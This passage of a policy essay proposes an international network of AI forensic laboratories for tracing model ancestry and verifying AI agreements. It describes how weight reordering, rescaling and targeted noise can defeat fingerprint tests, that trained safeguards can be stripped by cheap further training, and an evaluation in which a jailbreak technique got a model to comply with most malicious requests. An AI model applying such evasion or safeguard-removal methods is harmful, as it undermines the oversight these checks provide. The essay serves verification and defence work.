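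This matters only when the order of addition changes, which it usually doesn't for an identical job on an identical machine. But a server handles many users' requests together in a batch, and the programs that multiply the matrices choose an order that suits the batch's size. A user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server was. The numerical differences are tiny, but they can decide which token scores highest when two are nearly tied, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains. After that, the texts diverge because each new token depends on those before it.

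In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, gave a Qwen model with 235 billion weights the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 said that Feynman was born in Queens, New York, and the other eight said New York City. When the company switched to software that adds numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

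The fix slows the software, though not unreasonably for a laboratory. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds with an improved one. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that a second widely used system has adopted the approach.

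Running one request at a time removes the variation caused by batching but does not guarantee a repeatable answer. In *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026), every request ran alone, yet the answers could still depend on whether the server recalculated the beginning of a text or reused stored results from an earlier request. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed controls random sampling, but variation from the arithmetic can only be controlled with suitable software.

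Laboratories can manage such variation if they measure it. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, ran four models on three kinds of Nvidia chip and one kind of Huawei chip, and recorded how token probabilities shifted when other requests ran at the same time. The shifts were largest for tokens with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9 and much smaller for almost certain or almost impossible tokens. This pattern was similar for all the models and chips. They suggest that one run may be enough to estimate how much the output would vary, which would give a behavioural test something like the stated uncertainty of a mass spectrometer. However, they tested only models that fit on a single chip, and they expect more variation in larger setups.

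*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports similar evidence. In thousands of answers from OpenAI's service with fixed seeds, differences were rare and clustered at a few positions in the text. A laboratory could focus on tokens that hardly ever change and ignore those where the model's top choices are nearly tied.

Two laboratories in different countries would still not get identical answers. According to Thinking Machines Lab, a different chip or software version may return a different value, even if each machine repeats its own results exactly. The laboratories could solve this by using the same chips and software, but then any fault in the software would affect both.

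### When two laboratories make the same mistake

Suppose that each laboratory wrongly accuses an innocent developer with probability *p*. If the mistakes are unrelated, both laboratories accuse the same innocent developer with probability *p*². Usually they are related to some degree, and the correlation *r* measures how strongly, from 0 for unrelated mistakes to 1 for mistakes that always coincide. For two events with the same probability, the correlation is

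r = (P(both) − p²) ÷ (p(1 − p))

The top line is how much more often the mistakes coincide than chance would produce, and the bottom line is the largest value that this excess can take. Rearranging gives

P(both) = p² + r·p(1 − p)

With *p* at 5 per cent and *r* at 0.3, this is 0.0025 + 0.3 × 0.0475, or about 1.7 per cent.

| Correlation r | Both laboratories wrongly accuse | Chance that the second is wrong if the first is |
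|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 15% |
| 0.3 | 1.7% | 34% |
| 0.6 | 3.1% | 62% |
| 1 | 5% | 100% |

A correlation of 0.3 between the two laboratories' errors makes a false accusation by both almost seven times as likely as it would be if the errors were independent. At a correlation of 1, the second laboratory provides no check on the first.

A *p* of 5 per cent is realistic. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test on 30 related and 90 unrelated pairs of models. The test caught 90 per cent of the related pairs and wrongly flagged four of the unrelated ones (4.44 per cent). With so few pairs, the true rate of false flags could be anywhere from about 1 to 11 per cent, and the threshold was only a convenient working value.

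Some methods let the designer set the false alarm rate in advance. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) describes planting a statistical mark in a text collection and later testing whether a model learned from it. The test detected 73.4 per cent of models with seven billion weights when a tenth of the training data carried the mark and the false alarm rate was fixed at 1 per cent. A positive result was therefore 73.4 times as likely for a model that used the marked data as for one that did not. This figure is called the likelihood ratio.

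Two positive results from independent laboratories would give a combined likelihood ratio of about 5,400. If the laboratories' errors had a correlation of 0.3, for missed detections as well as false alarms, the ratio would be only about 195. The difference matters a great deal when few suspected models used the marked data. If one in a hundred did, a positive result raises the probability that a particular model did to 43 per cent. A second positive raises it to 98 per cent if the errors are independent, but only to 66 per cent if their correlation is 0.3.

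Nuclear laboratories' measurements are partly independent even without special planning, because the laboratories measure different cloths and the scatter in their atom counts is unrelated. Laboratories can also design their measurements to be more independent, as Geel and the IAEA did when they measured the uranium in Jülich's particles. The two laboratories used different kinds of mass spectrometer and different tracers, and neither saw the other's results. Their values agreed within the stated uncertainties. However, staff in Geel had picked up the particles for both laboratories under a microscope, so a miscount in the IAEA's samples would have caused an error in the IAEA's result.

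Exact copies remove random error, the kind most likely to differ between laboratories. The remaining errors come from the method. If an unrelated model happens to have a profile like Qwen's, every laboratory that uses the profile method will wrongly flag it, so sending the file to more of them would not reveal the mistake.

Shared software is one reason to expect a high correlation. *Same Request, Different Answer* cites a study in which changing only the program that ran a model moved its benchmark scores by up to 16.6 points. Two institutes that use the same program would be off by the same amount and would mistake their agreement for confirmation. Similarly, three institutes shared a faulty task in the joint tests of AI agents.

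Published methods are less varied than they appear. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) compares several fingerprints, three of which (REEF, CREF and AttnDiff) measure similarity with centred kernel alignment. The spectral method with the four false alarms does too. A government could therefore send a suspect model to four laboratories, each using a different one of these methods, and all four results would depend on the same measure of similarity.

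*TokenPrint* explains that a model that inherited another's weights and a model trained independently on overlapping text can produce the same fingerprint, and that no score based on that fingerprint can then tell them apart. Because most developers draw on the same public web pages, a laboratory that looks only at answers could plausibly mistake shared data for copying. *TokenPrint* therefore requires evidence from the weights before anyone claims that one model was copied from another. Orientation tests like the one in the Pangu dispute could supply that evidence, because they respond to a shared starting point, whereas shared data alone did not produce a match.

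Estimating *r* would take many control models. If two laboratories, each with a 5 per cent false alarm rate, examined the same 300 innocent models, both would be expected to wrongly accuse the same model 0.75 times if their errors were unrelated, and five times if the correlation were 0.3. That difference would usually be detectable. With 60 models, the expected numbers are 0.15 and 1, which are too close to distinguish. In practice, a network would have to judge the correlation mostly from how its laboratories work.

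### Hiding a model's identity

Replacing a model's name with a code number hides little about it. The weights file shows how many layers the model has and how wide they are, and the tokenizer often differs between model families. An examiner could also ask the model who made it, or calculate the file's hash and compare it with the hashes of public files.

The laboratory that sends out the samples could disguise the weights. A neural network contains many interchangeable parts, as a toy network with two neurons shows:

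y = 3 × max(0, 2x) + 5 × max(0, −x)

The network's incoming weights are 2 and −1, and its outgoing weights are 3 and 5. Swapping the two neurons changes the order to −1, 2 and 5, 3 but leaves the sum the same. Doubling a neuron's incoming weight and halving its outgoing weight also leaves the sum the same, since 1.5 × max(0, 4x) equals 3 × max(0, 2x). The file now looks different and has a different hash, but the network gives the same output for every x.

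Reordering and rescaling both work on real language models. *FNF* (2026) notes that they leave the outputs unchanged and defeat simple comparisons of weights. In *SELF* (2025), reordering a whole model changed its attention weights substantially but moved its raw output scores by only 8.21 × 10⁻⁵, which is rounding error. SELF's fingerprint hardly changed and still identified the model. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* likewise reports that, on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, a method that compared weights position by position lost much of its signal when neurons were reordered, while several other methods were almost unaffected.

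So disguising a model need not erase the evidence, but which evidence survives depends on the disguise. Reordering doesn't affect the attention profile, because the spread of a set of numbers is the same in any order, but rescaling can ruin it. In many models, doubling a layer's Q weights and halving its K weights doesn't change any output, and doing this by a different factor in each layer would produce any desired Q profile. A network that disguised its samples would have to check every disguise against every method its laboratories use.

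Reordering would also fail to disguise a model from a curious laboratory. A good ancestry test still works on a reordered model, so the analyst could identify it by running the test against a collection of public models, which the network has asked for anyway. Answering a question such as "which model does this one descend from?" means identifying its source. A laboratory analyzing a swipe, by contrast, can report the isotopes in a grain without knowing which plant it came from.

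An analyst who knows only a model's family can often guess the developer's country, which is what a sample's code most needs to hide. *The Cross-Architecture Substrate* (2026) describes a fingerprint for image models that recognises a model's kind and architecture fairly well but cannot identify its exact parent. Its recognition score is 0.92, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Adding noise to a model's weights is a bigger problem for a laboratory than reordering them, because noise damages the evidence. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* describes adding targeted noise to a Qwen model. Its similarity to a related model fell to 0.891, and its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by about 3 per cent. The test on 120 pairs used 0.9 as the threshold for calling two models related. The settings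 differed, so the two similarity figures are not strictly comparable, but a similar amount of noise could plausibly turn a correct match into a miss. The layers, tokenizer and most of the answers would still identify the model.

The network can hide an accusation more easily than a model's identity. If it sends a laboratory twenty models and asks for the ancestry of each, the analyst may recognise every one of them without knowing which is under suspicion or who complained. This protects against an analyst who would examine the suspect model more closely than the others, but offers less protection against a laboratory that wants to help its own country's companies, because that laboratory can favour all of them.

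### Known answers for training

A certificate for reference uranium relies on a physical property, the isotope ratio, which is the same in every laboratory. No comparable constant links a model's weights to the amount of computing used to train it. A model's file is the same size whether its developer trained it on one trillion tokens or ten. Better data or training methods can produce the same ability with less computing, and a developer can waste any amount on a run that goes badly.

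Staeves and colleagues argue that because developers still train largely by trying many configurations and keeping the best, an investigator can rarely tell from a model's behaviour whether somebody introduced a property deliberately. They know of no forensic technique that predicts how a training choice will affect the finished model. Without one, a laboratory cannot calculate backwards from the weights to the training.

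It can, however, test its methods on reference models, whose training history is documented. These would be most useful for ancestry tests, which had too few controls in the Pangu dispute. The unrelated reference models should resemble the suspect model, because otherwise a test may succeed just by recognising a different architecture. The spectral method passed a check of this kind. On pairs of models with the same depth and dimensions, it scored between 0.98 and 1 (where 1 is perfect), depending on its settings.

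Reference models could support less certainty about training data. Huang and colleagues estimate the mixture of data used in fine-tuning, and they need a reference model to learn how each kind of data changes the weights. They note that the right one is often unclear, since a developer may have stopped early or trained for too long. Their estimates held up when they took references from different stages of training. For BERT, simulated intermediate stages also worked as well as real ones, so a reference collection may not need to keep every checkpoint. But these tests used small, old models, and nobody has shown the same at the scale of a current model.

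With reference models, a laboratory could only estimate a suspect model's training compute by comparison. If it had models trained with the same recipe on one, two, four and eight trillion tokens, it might place the suspect between two of them. The estimate would be useless if the suspect's developer had used another recipe, and the laboratory would usually have no way to know.

The histories themselves need checking. According to *Training Witnesses* (2026), statistical tests can usually show that a model did use certain data but not that it didn't. A reference model needs the second kind of proof, because a record that leaves out an extra month of training is worse than no record. *Training Witnesses* proposes taking quick fingerprints of the model's state at each step during training, and claims that these can show that the developer did not use particular data. Cryptographic proofs of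 the entire calculation are stronger, but Casper and colleagues call them computationally prohibitive for training runs with trillions of data points and billions of weights.

A network could avoid much of this by training its own reference models, since it would then know their histories first-hand. Jülich can make a uranium particle that closely resembles one from a weapons plant, but a reference model that closely resembled a frontier model would cost about as much as a frontier model. The network would have to train small models and hope that its methods work the same way on large ones.

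Reference models also become outdated as developers change their architectures and training methods. Uranium-235 takes about 700 million years to lose half its atoms, so decay will not make the composition on Jülich's certificate out of date. Bengio and colleagues estimate that open-weight models are three to twelve months behind the best closed ones in ability. On that estimate, open models would overtake a reference model that matched today's best closed models within about a year. This is only a rough guide to how fast a reference collection for data or scale would become outdated, because it measures ability rather than training methods. The problem is milder for ancestry, because a model descended from Llama 2 will still be descended from it in ten years, and the network only has to add new families as they appear.

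### What a thief or a cheat could do

A typical swipe carries two to three billionths of a gram of natural uranium, according to Venchiarutti and colleagues. A thief would need more than 300 billion swipes to collect a kilogram. The IAEA has to protect the samples against tampering and contamination, but it doesn't have to worry that a laboratory will build something with them.

An open-weight model isn't a problem either, because anyone can already download it. But an investigation may lead to a model that its developer has not released, for example because the suspect file appears to descend from it. The laboratory would then need the unreleased weights, and anyone who stole a copy would have the complete product. The thief could run the model without the developer's monitoring and filters, and could remove the safeguards trained into the weights. Casper and colleagues report that in outside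 tests, the best methods for making safeguards hard to remove have resisted only several hundred steps of further training. Even if a model withstood thousands of steps, removing its safeguards might take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

Each additional laboratory is another place from which the weights could be stolen. If each had a 1 per cent chance of a leak in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 2 per cent with two laboratories and 15 per cent with sixteen. A leak cannot be undone, because the thief can copy the file as easily as the laboratories did. The IAEA becomes more confident in its results by sending samples to more laboratories, but an AI network that did this with unreleased weights would also increase the risk of a leak.

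In principle, a laboratory could calculate with encrypted weights that it cannot read, but Casper and colleagues report that current systems can handle only models with tens of millions of weights, roughly a hundredth as many as a small modern language model has. A laboratory could instead receive only a summary, such as the 192 numbers of an attention profile, which would be useless to a thief. But if the developer calculated the summary, the laboratory would have to trust the party it was investigating.

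Opportunities for deceit also differ. A nuclear plant operator can clean a room before each inspection. A developer can alter the weights for as long as it likes before publication, and can check whether its model would pass the laboratories' published tests. After publication, it cannot change the copies of the original file on other people's computers. If a better test appears five years later, a laboratory can run it on a file that the developer could not have prepared for that test.

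Altering weights can also make a model worse, as the targeted noise did, whereas cleaning a room does the plant little harm. This is only a limited deterrent, because some alterations do no damage. Reordering the weights does not harm the model, although good tests are unaffected by it, and further training can even improve a model while weakening some traces of its origin. Casper and colleagues say that ancestry methods need to become more robust against developers who actively hide a model's origin. They also say that ordinary changes such as fine-tuning, merging, removing parts or rounding the weights can make some watermarks undetectable.

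Developers routinely make the same changes for innocent reasons. A nuclear plant can dissolve, dry and heat uranium without changing its isotope ratio, so an unusual ratio still needs an explanation. Traces may be missing from a model without any wrongdoing, so a laboratory that reported their absence as tampering would often be wrong.

Dust from a nuclear plant also gets out on shoes, tools and sleeves, whether or not the operator wants it to. Weights usually get out because somebody publishes them, so a developer that wants to hide a training run can keep the model to itself, leaving the laboratories nothing to examine.

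## What a multinational network of AI forensic laboratories would need

Most researchers who work on verifying AI agreements start with chips, because the hardware for large-scale training is harder to hide than a model. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose six kinds of evidence. Three come from hardware: security features inside AI chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three come from whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence.

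Baker and colleagues do not include analysis of published weights among the six. They want to oversee any use of thousands of chips over several months, even by a state determined to hide it, and such a state would be unlikely to publish the resulting model. But they expect that states could evade the hardware checks until research on those checks has made substantial progress. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues likewise judge that states cannot yet verify rules on computing in data centres, but could after five years of serious effort. Laboratories can already download and test published models, so they could do useful work in the meantime.

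Harack and colleagues rely mainly on special verification hardware and a data centre that rival states have checked together. Among further mechanisms, they list a registry of models and a way of attesting to a model's fingerprint, both of which would help a laboratory trace a model's ancestry. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) comes closest to laboratory work when it discusses how one state could test another's model without stealing it. They wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to be able to halt AI development. MIRI's *Summary* of their work adds that, as of 2026, AI abilities are still growing faster than evaluators' ability to test them.

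Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looks for AI equivalents of 24 tools that the IAEA uses. She discusses three in detail: a database of public information, voluntary reporting by developers and inventories of hardware. None of these needs a laboratory. She rates the database as the most feasible, because it needs nobody's permission, and the inventories as the least feasible, because no authority can demand them. A search for undeclared training has the same problem, since it presupposes that developers have a duty to declare their training. Krawec also recommends an international research initiative on verification, partly because formal standards for verifying AI development do not yet exist.

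Critics of an "IAEA for AI" mostly have a regulator in mind. Krawec cites Horowitz and Kahn, who call nuclear non-proliferation the wrong framework for AI, and lists a 2023 article whose title suggests that its author, Ian Stewart, doubts the IAEA model is best for regulating AI. According to her, critics usually point to general differences in technology, enforcement or the role of states. These objections carry less weight against a network of laboratories, because laboratories can download public files without having authority over anyone.

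*Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) points out that the IAEA cannot punish a state and can only refer the matter to others. The paper does not discuss laboratories, but this caution does apply to them. The IAEA's findings on Iran led to sanctions and then to an agreement, which the United States left in 2018. In the chemical field, the OPCW suspended Syria's privileges, but Russia's support for Syria blocked stricter measures in the UN Security Council. A network of AI laboratories could likewise make a correct finding about an undeclared model that leads to no action.

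### The coordinator and the laboratories' tasks

An AI network can copy the IAEA's separation of measurement from judgement. A coordinating office would receive developers' declarations in confidence, as Krawec suggests for hardware inventories, and would never show them to the laboratories. The office would ask a laboratory which reference model, if any, a given model descends from, then compare the answer with the declarations.

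Coded labels cannot hide a model's identity from the laboratories, so the coordinator would have to hide which model is under suspicion by sending it along with others. The coordinator should also record the model file's hash, the test and its threshold before anyone runs the test, which nobody did in the Pangu dispute.

Gaps in the reference collection could cause false alarms. Suppose a company trains a large model, declares it, keeps it private and publishes a smaller version made by removing parts of it. A laboratory that has never seen the large model will find no ancestor for the smaller one, and an honest company will come under suspicion. Developers would therefore have to deposit a fingerprint of each declared model that they do not publish. Someone from the network should watch the developer calculate the fingerprint, because otherwise the network would have to trust the developer's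 result.

Every state also has to trust the coordinator, because it knows which samples are controls. The OPCW could have eased a similar problem in the Salisbury dispute with a sealed description of its control sample, and an AI coordinator could do the same with a hash. Before sending out the models, it would record which are controls and the correct answers, add a long random number so that nobody can guess the text, and publish a hash of the whole record. If somebody later misrepresents a control, the coordinator can publish the record, and anyone can check that it matches the hash. Controls revealed this way should not be reused.

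The IAEA's practice of qualifying laboratories by task would carry over almost unchanged. One laboratory might qualify to trace a model's ancestry from its weights and another to trace it from the model's answers. Separate qualifications make sense because AuditBench suggests that an examiner who does well on one kind of planted model may do badly on another. No laboratory could qualify to estimate the amount of training from weights alone, so the network should refuse such requests rather than issue an estimate under a laboratory's name.

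The IAEA's two-to-five-year qualification process would be too slow, and it is unnecessary because the coordinator can send hundreds of test files electronically and score the answers within days. But a laboratory that qualified on last year's models may fail on a new architecture, so the OPCW's rule of at least one test a year is a better pattern than a qualification with no published end date.

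### Two hundred models and two undeclared ones

Suppose that the network examines 200 released models, of which two came from undeclared training. Each laboratory wrongly flags 5 per cent of the declared models and catches 90 per cent of the undeclared ones. A single laboratory would then raise

198 × 0.05 = 9.9

false alarms, and find 1.8 of the two undeclared models on average. About 15 per cent of its alarms would be right.

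| When the network raises an alarm | False alarms | Undeclared models found | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One laboratory flags the model | 9.9 | 1.8 | 15% |
| Either of two laboratories flags it, errors unrelated | 19.3 | 2.0 | 9% |
| Both flag it, errors unrelated | 0.5 | 1.6 | 77% |
| Both flag it, error correlation 0.3 | 3.3 | 1.7 | 34% |

The third and fourth rows use the shared-error formula from the comparison with split swipes. A second laboratory helps a lot if its mistakes are unrelated to the first's, but if their mistakes have a correlation of 0.3, two out of three joint accusations would still be wrong. These shares depend heavily on how common undeclared models are. If 20 of the 200 were undeclared, about two thirds of a single laboratory's accusations would be right.

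Adding more laboratories does not solve this. One simple way to get a correlation of 0.3 is to assume that on 30 per cent of models all the laboratories give the same answer, because they share software or data, and that otherwise they err independently. Three laboratories that must all agree would then raise 3.0 false alarms instead of 3.3. Ten laboratories would also raise about 3.0, because the shared mistakes alone account for

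198 × 0.3 × 0.05 ≈ 3.0

On average, the ten laboratories would find only one of the two undeclared models, because any of them can miss a model. If the network reduced the correlation between two laboratories to 0.1, there would be about 1.4 false alarms.

An AI coordinator therefore has to adapt the IAEA's practice of using at least two laboratories so that their errors are independent. For example, one laboratory could examine the orientation of the vocabulary weights while another examines the model's answers to questions that few other models can handle. The two should not share code. Baker and colleagues follow the same principle with their six largely independent kinds of evidence. The drawback is that the second method will often be weaker. If it catches only 70 per cent of undeclared models, two unrelated laboratories together would find an average of 1.3 of the two undeclared models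 instead of 1.6.

### How many controls these figures need

A network would have to measure the 5 per cent before relying on it. The controls are fairly easy to make if the question is ancestry. For a declared control, the coordinator fine-tunes or prunes a reference model and checks whether the laboratory finds the parent. For an undeclared control, the coordinator removes a base model from the laboratory's collection and sends the laboratory a descendant of that model. The right answer is that the descendant has no ancestor in the collection.

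The network would need about 300 declared controls to estimate a laboratory's false alarm rate to within roughly 2.5 percentage points if the true rate is 5 per cent. It would need about 140 undeclared controls to estimate a detection rate of 90 per cent to within 5 points.

The rate at which two laboratories make the same false accusation is harder to establish, because such cases are rare. If the two never falsely accuse the same model in 300 controls, their joint rate is probably below 1 per cent, by the rule of three. But two laboratories with unrelated errors would have only a 47 per cent chance of passing that test. A test that used 630 controls and allowed up to two joint errors would set the same 1 per cent limit, and the two would pass about 79 per cent of the time. Even a 1 per cent joint rate would produce about two false alarms among 198 models, as many as there are undeclared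 models to find.

Analyzing 630 controls would take a laptop only 21 hours at modelDNA's two minutes per control. But modelDNA's collection has 37 base models, so 630 controls made from them would include many near-repeats. A method that fails on one family of models would fail on all its descendants. The network could therefore establish how well its laboratories do on known families, but it would know much less about how they would do on a new family, which is what undeclared training is most likely to produce.

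### Reports and appeals

In the case that matters, a laboratory can report at most that it found no ancestor among the models in its collection, which does not establish that somebody hid a training run.

The IAEA does not publish its findings on individual swipe samples, but a network of AI laboratories should publish its findings on released models. Anyone can test a public file, so if the network does not publish, the first published analysis may come from a group like HonestAGI. Each report should give the model file's hash, the method, the score, the threshold and the laboratory's record on controls for that task. It should also state what the method cannot detect, especially distillation. Publishing every test before use would help developers evade them, so the network could keep some secret and publish each one after using it.

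AI forensics could improve on the nuclear system's handling of appeals, because an accused developer already has the file and can repeat the measurement, whereas a state has no known right to a duplicate of the inspectors' swipe sample. The developer should also be able to request a third laboratory that uses a different method, and to show training records, especially early checkpoints, to examiners who have signed a confidentiality agreement. Harack and colleagues list the burden of proving a negative among the challenges of verification, so the network should treat missing records as a gap in the evidence rather than an admission of guilt.

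Appeals also need deadlines. In 2018 the BZ claim circulated for four days before the OPCW answered it. A coordinator that had published the hash of its control list could answer such a claim within hours, if its rules let it reply publicly to a government. But an AI case may never be fully settled, so the network would have to publicly correct old reports when a better test contradicts them.

### Unreleased models stay with the owner

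The IAEA's practice of sending samples to several laboratories would not work at all for unreleased models, because each copy could be stolen. Examiners would have to examine the model where it is held.

Scher and Thiergart describe the most promising arrangement, in which a laboratory could test a model on the owner's premises inside a trusted execution environment. This is a protected area of a chip that can run only code both sides have approved and reveals neither side's data to the other. The laboratory sends its test program, and the owner checks that the program cannot copy the weights out. Both sides watch the machine load the model and record the hash. The program then runs, and only an agreed result leaves the building, such as a match score for each reference model. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state, but say that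 physical access can often make up for missing technology.

Controls would also help detect tampering. An owner in charge of the building could alter the machine so that it reports no match for anything. The laboratory can check for this by running models with known parents through the same machine, without telling the owner which models are the controls.

None of this shows that the owner has loaded the right model. If the public can use the model through the developer's service, examiners can put the same questions to the service and the loaded copy and compare the answers, allowing for small differences caused by batching and rounding. If nobody outside the company can use the model, the owner can present a different one. Examiners would then need evidence that a laboratory can follow up but will rarely find itself, such as chip records that leave thousands of chips unaccounted for or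 a whistleblower who can name the training run.

Access to the owner's premises could also let examiners check the scale of training, which laboratories cannot estimate from published weights. Scher and Thiergart discuss re-running part of a developer's declared work in a data centre that all parties trust. If a developer says that it trained from one checkpoint to the next on certain data, examiners can repeat a randomly chosen stretch and see whether they get the same weights. Together with a count of the available chip-hours, this can show whether any were left over for an undeclared run. However, Scher and Thiergart call a mutually trusted facility "a tall order", and Baker and colleagues say that the small secure clusters for this work have yet to be built.

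The owner would also keep the only copy. The IAEA can take a spare cloth from its archive in Seibersdorf, but a second AI laboratory would have to ask the owner for another visit. The recorded hash would show whether the owner had swapped the file, but the laboratory could not use it to recover a deleted file.

### American and Chinese laboratories judging each other's models

The work of CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, comes closest to one country's laboratory examining another's models. It measures what Chinese models can do rather than where they came from, but its evaluations raise the same questions of trust as forensic analysis would.

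In September 2025 CAISI, part of the American standards agency NIST, compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's announcement, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, reports that the best American model did better on almost every benchmark. When testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. In the announcement, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the evaluation clearly showed that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous. CAISI did the evaluation under a White House plan that directs it to assess "adversary" AI systems.

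The scores may well be right, but Chinese readers had good reason to discount them. If the IAEA let a host country's energy minister announce a laboratory's results, other countries would stop trusting that laboratory.

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro is a better example of a laboratory report. CAISI (2026) chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, ran the downloaded weights on rented chips, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to rule out a configuration error. CAISI found the model level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old, whereas DeepSeek's figures had put it level with American models that were about two months old.

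Much of the difference came from tests that outsiders cannot run. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, V4 Pro scored 90 per cent and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 91. On PortBench, an unpublished programming test that CAISI built, V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and Opus 60. The public questions may have leaked into DeepSeek's training data, or the private test may suit American models. DeepSeek cannot check the private test because CAISI has the only copy. A multinational network could give the test to a laboratory in a third country, which would run it on the same models and report any faults.

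Other institutes have provided some confirmation. UK AISI found that V4 Pro performed about as well on 70 narrow cybersecurity tasks as an American model released five months earlier. This does not contradict the eight-month estimate, because the tests differ, and both institutes put the Chinese model behind. In July 2026 they jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports an overall score of 32.2 per cent, against an average of 76.2 for top American models that the institutes did not name. CAISI says they ran only selected tests because of how the model was hosted. Britain's agreement is useful to scientists, but Beijing is unlikely to see a close American ally as neutral.

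Evaluation results have not settled the debate in Washington over China's position in AI either. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian, of the research organisation GovAI, observes that evaluations have consistently shown Chinese models behind over the past year, while Americans have kept describing China as catching up or even winning. Qian attributes this largely to fear of losing a race.

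A network could use the rivalry between the United States and China if it accounted for each side's bias. Suppose an American laboratory flags 90 per cent of undeclared Chinese models and 5 per cent of declared ones, while a Chinese laboratory, reluctant to accuse a Chinese company, flags only 60 per cent and 1 per cent. A flag from the American laboratory is then 18 times as likely for an undeclared model as for a declared one, and a flag from the Chinese laboratory is 60 times as likely, so the Chinese laboratory's accusation is stronger evidence. Its clearance is much weaker evidence, because it cuts the odds of a violation by a factor of about 2.5, compared with about 9.5 for a clearance from the American laboratory.

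Requiring both laboratories to agree would detect only 54 per cent of the undeclared Chinese models, even if the laboratories' errors were unrelated, and would in effect give each government a veto over findings against its own companies. If the laboratories disagree, it would be better to bring in one from a third country. The coordinator would estimate each laboratory's bias by comparing its error rates on Chinese and American controls, but a laboratory that recognises the controls may report honestly on those and not on the other models.

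These laboratories cannot use model weights to test the accusation that the two countries are most likely to quarrel over. According to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026), the FBI and two other American agencies said on 8 September that Chinese developers had extracted capabilities from advanced American models by distillation, which copies no weights. An examiner would have to look for evidence of distillation in the models' answers or in records of who sent the American services millions of questions. The American companies hold those records.

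### Who could host the network

The AI institutes' network has already done joint testing, but it has no Chinese or Russian member and no known technical test for joining. It could still open proficiency tests to outsiders, as the European organisers of NUSIMEP did for laboratories outside the IAEA's network. Chinese laboratories could then take part without their government joining.

Some of the necessary people already work together. The contributors to the 2026 Singapore Consensus include staff of the British, Japanese and Korean institutes, the Shanghai AI Lab and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. Bengio and colleagues list tracing tools and secure access for independent evaluators among the shared research priorities. Singapore convened the group, so it is a plausible home for a coordinator.

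A new body could include both the United States and China from the start. Krawec suggests placing a research initiative within an existing organisation, such as the Global Partnership on AI at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), or forming an alliance of public and private organisations that promotes American and Chinese collaboration. China is not a member of the OECD, so the alliance looks more suitable. Either would face President Trump's declared opposition to "any form of globalist regulation", which VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes from November 2026. A government that dislikes the laboratories' findings could easily call them regulators, even if they only take measurements.

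California offers a different model. CIO Dive reported that in September 2026 its governor signed two laws on independent assessment of AI. Senate Bill 813 covers organisations that verify whether AI systems comply with state law, and Assembly Bill (AB) 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. According to a digest CalMatters published before the signing, AB 1405 provides for investigations, removal from the registry and protection for whistleblowers on an auditor's staff. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of a 2025 version lists a confidentiality exception for quality-control reviews by peers. A laboratory network would need such an exception to compare its members' work.

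The power to remove an auditor publicly is an advantage over the IAEA, which publishes no rule for expelling a laboratory. Registered auditors could do much of the work for a multinational network, particularly on the premises of American companies, but they could not run it. The registry gives them no standing in China or the European Union, and auditors that also sell services to developers may hesitate to accuse them. A coordinator could accept registration as evidence of independence but would still have to test an auditor's measurements itself.

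In September 2026 the US and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Before the two countries' leaders met in Shenzhen that month, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the talks would aim to share best practices for testing advanced models and set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. He did not mention joint laboratories. After the meeting he said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA notes that no written statement from the talks includes this. An unwritten understanding is a poor basis for a network that has to hold confidential declarations for years.

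Sharing test practices could still include a proficiency test. Each side would fine-tune a few hundred small models from public ones, publish a hash of the answers and send the files to the other side's laboratories. Neither side would have to reveal a frontier model or admit an inspector. The scores would give each government its first estimate of how often the other's laboratories are wrong when tracing a model's ancestry.
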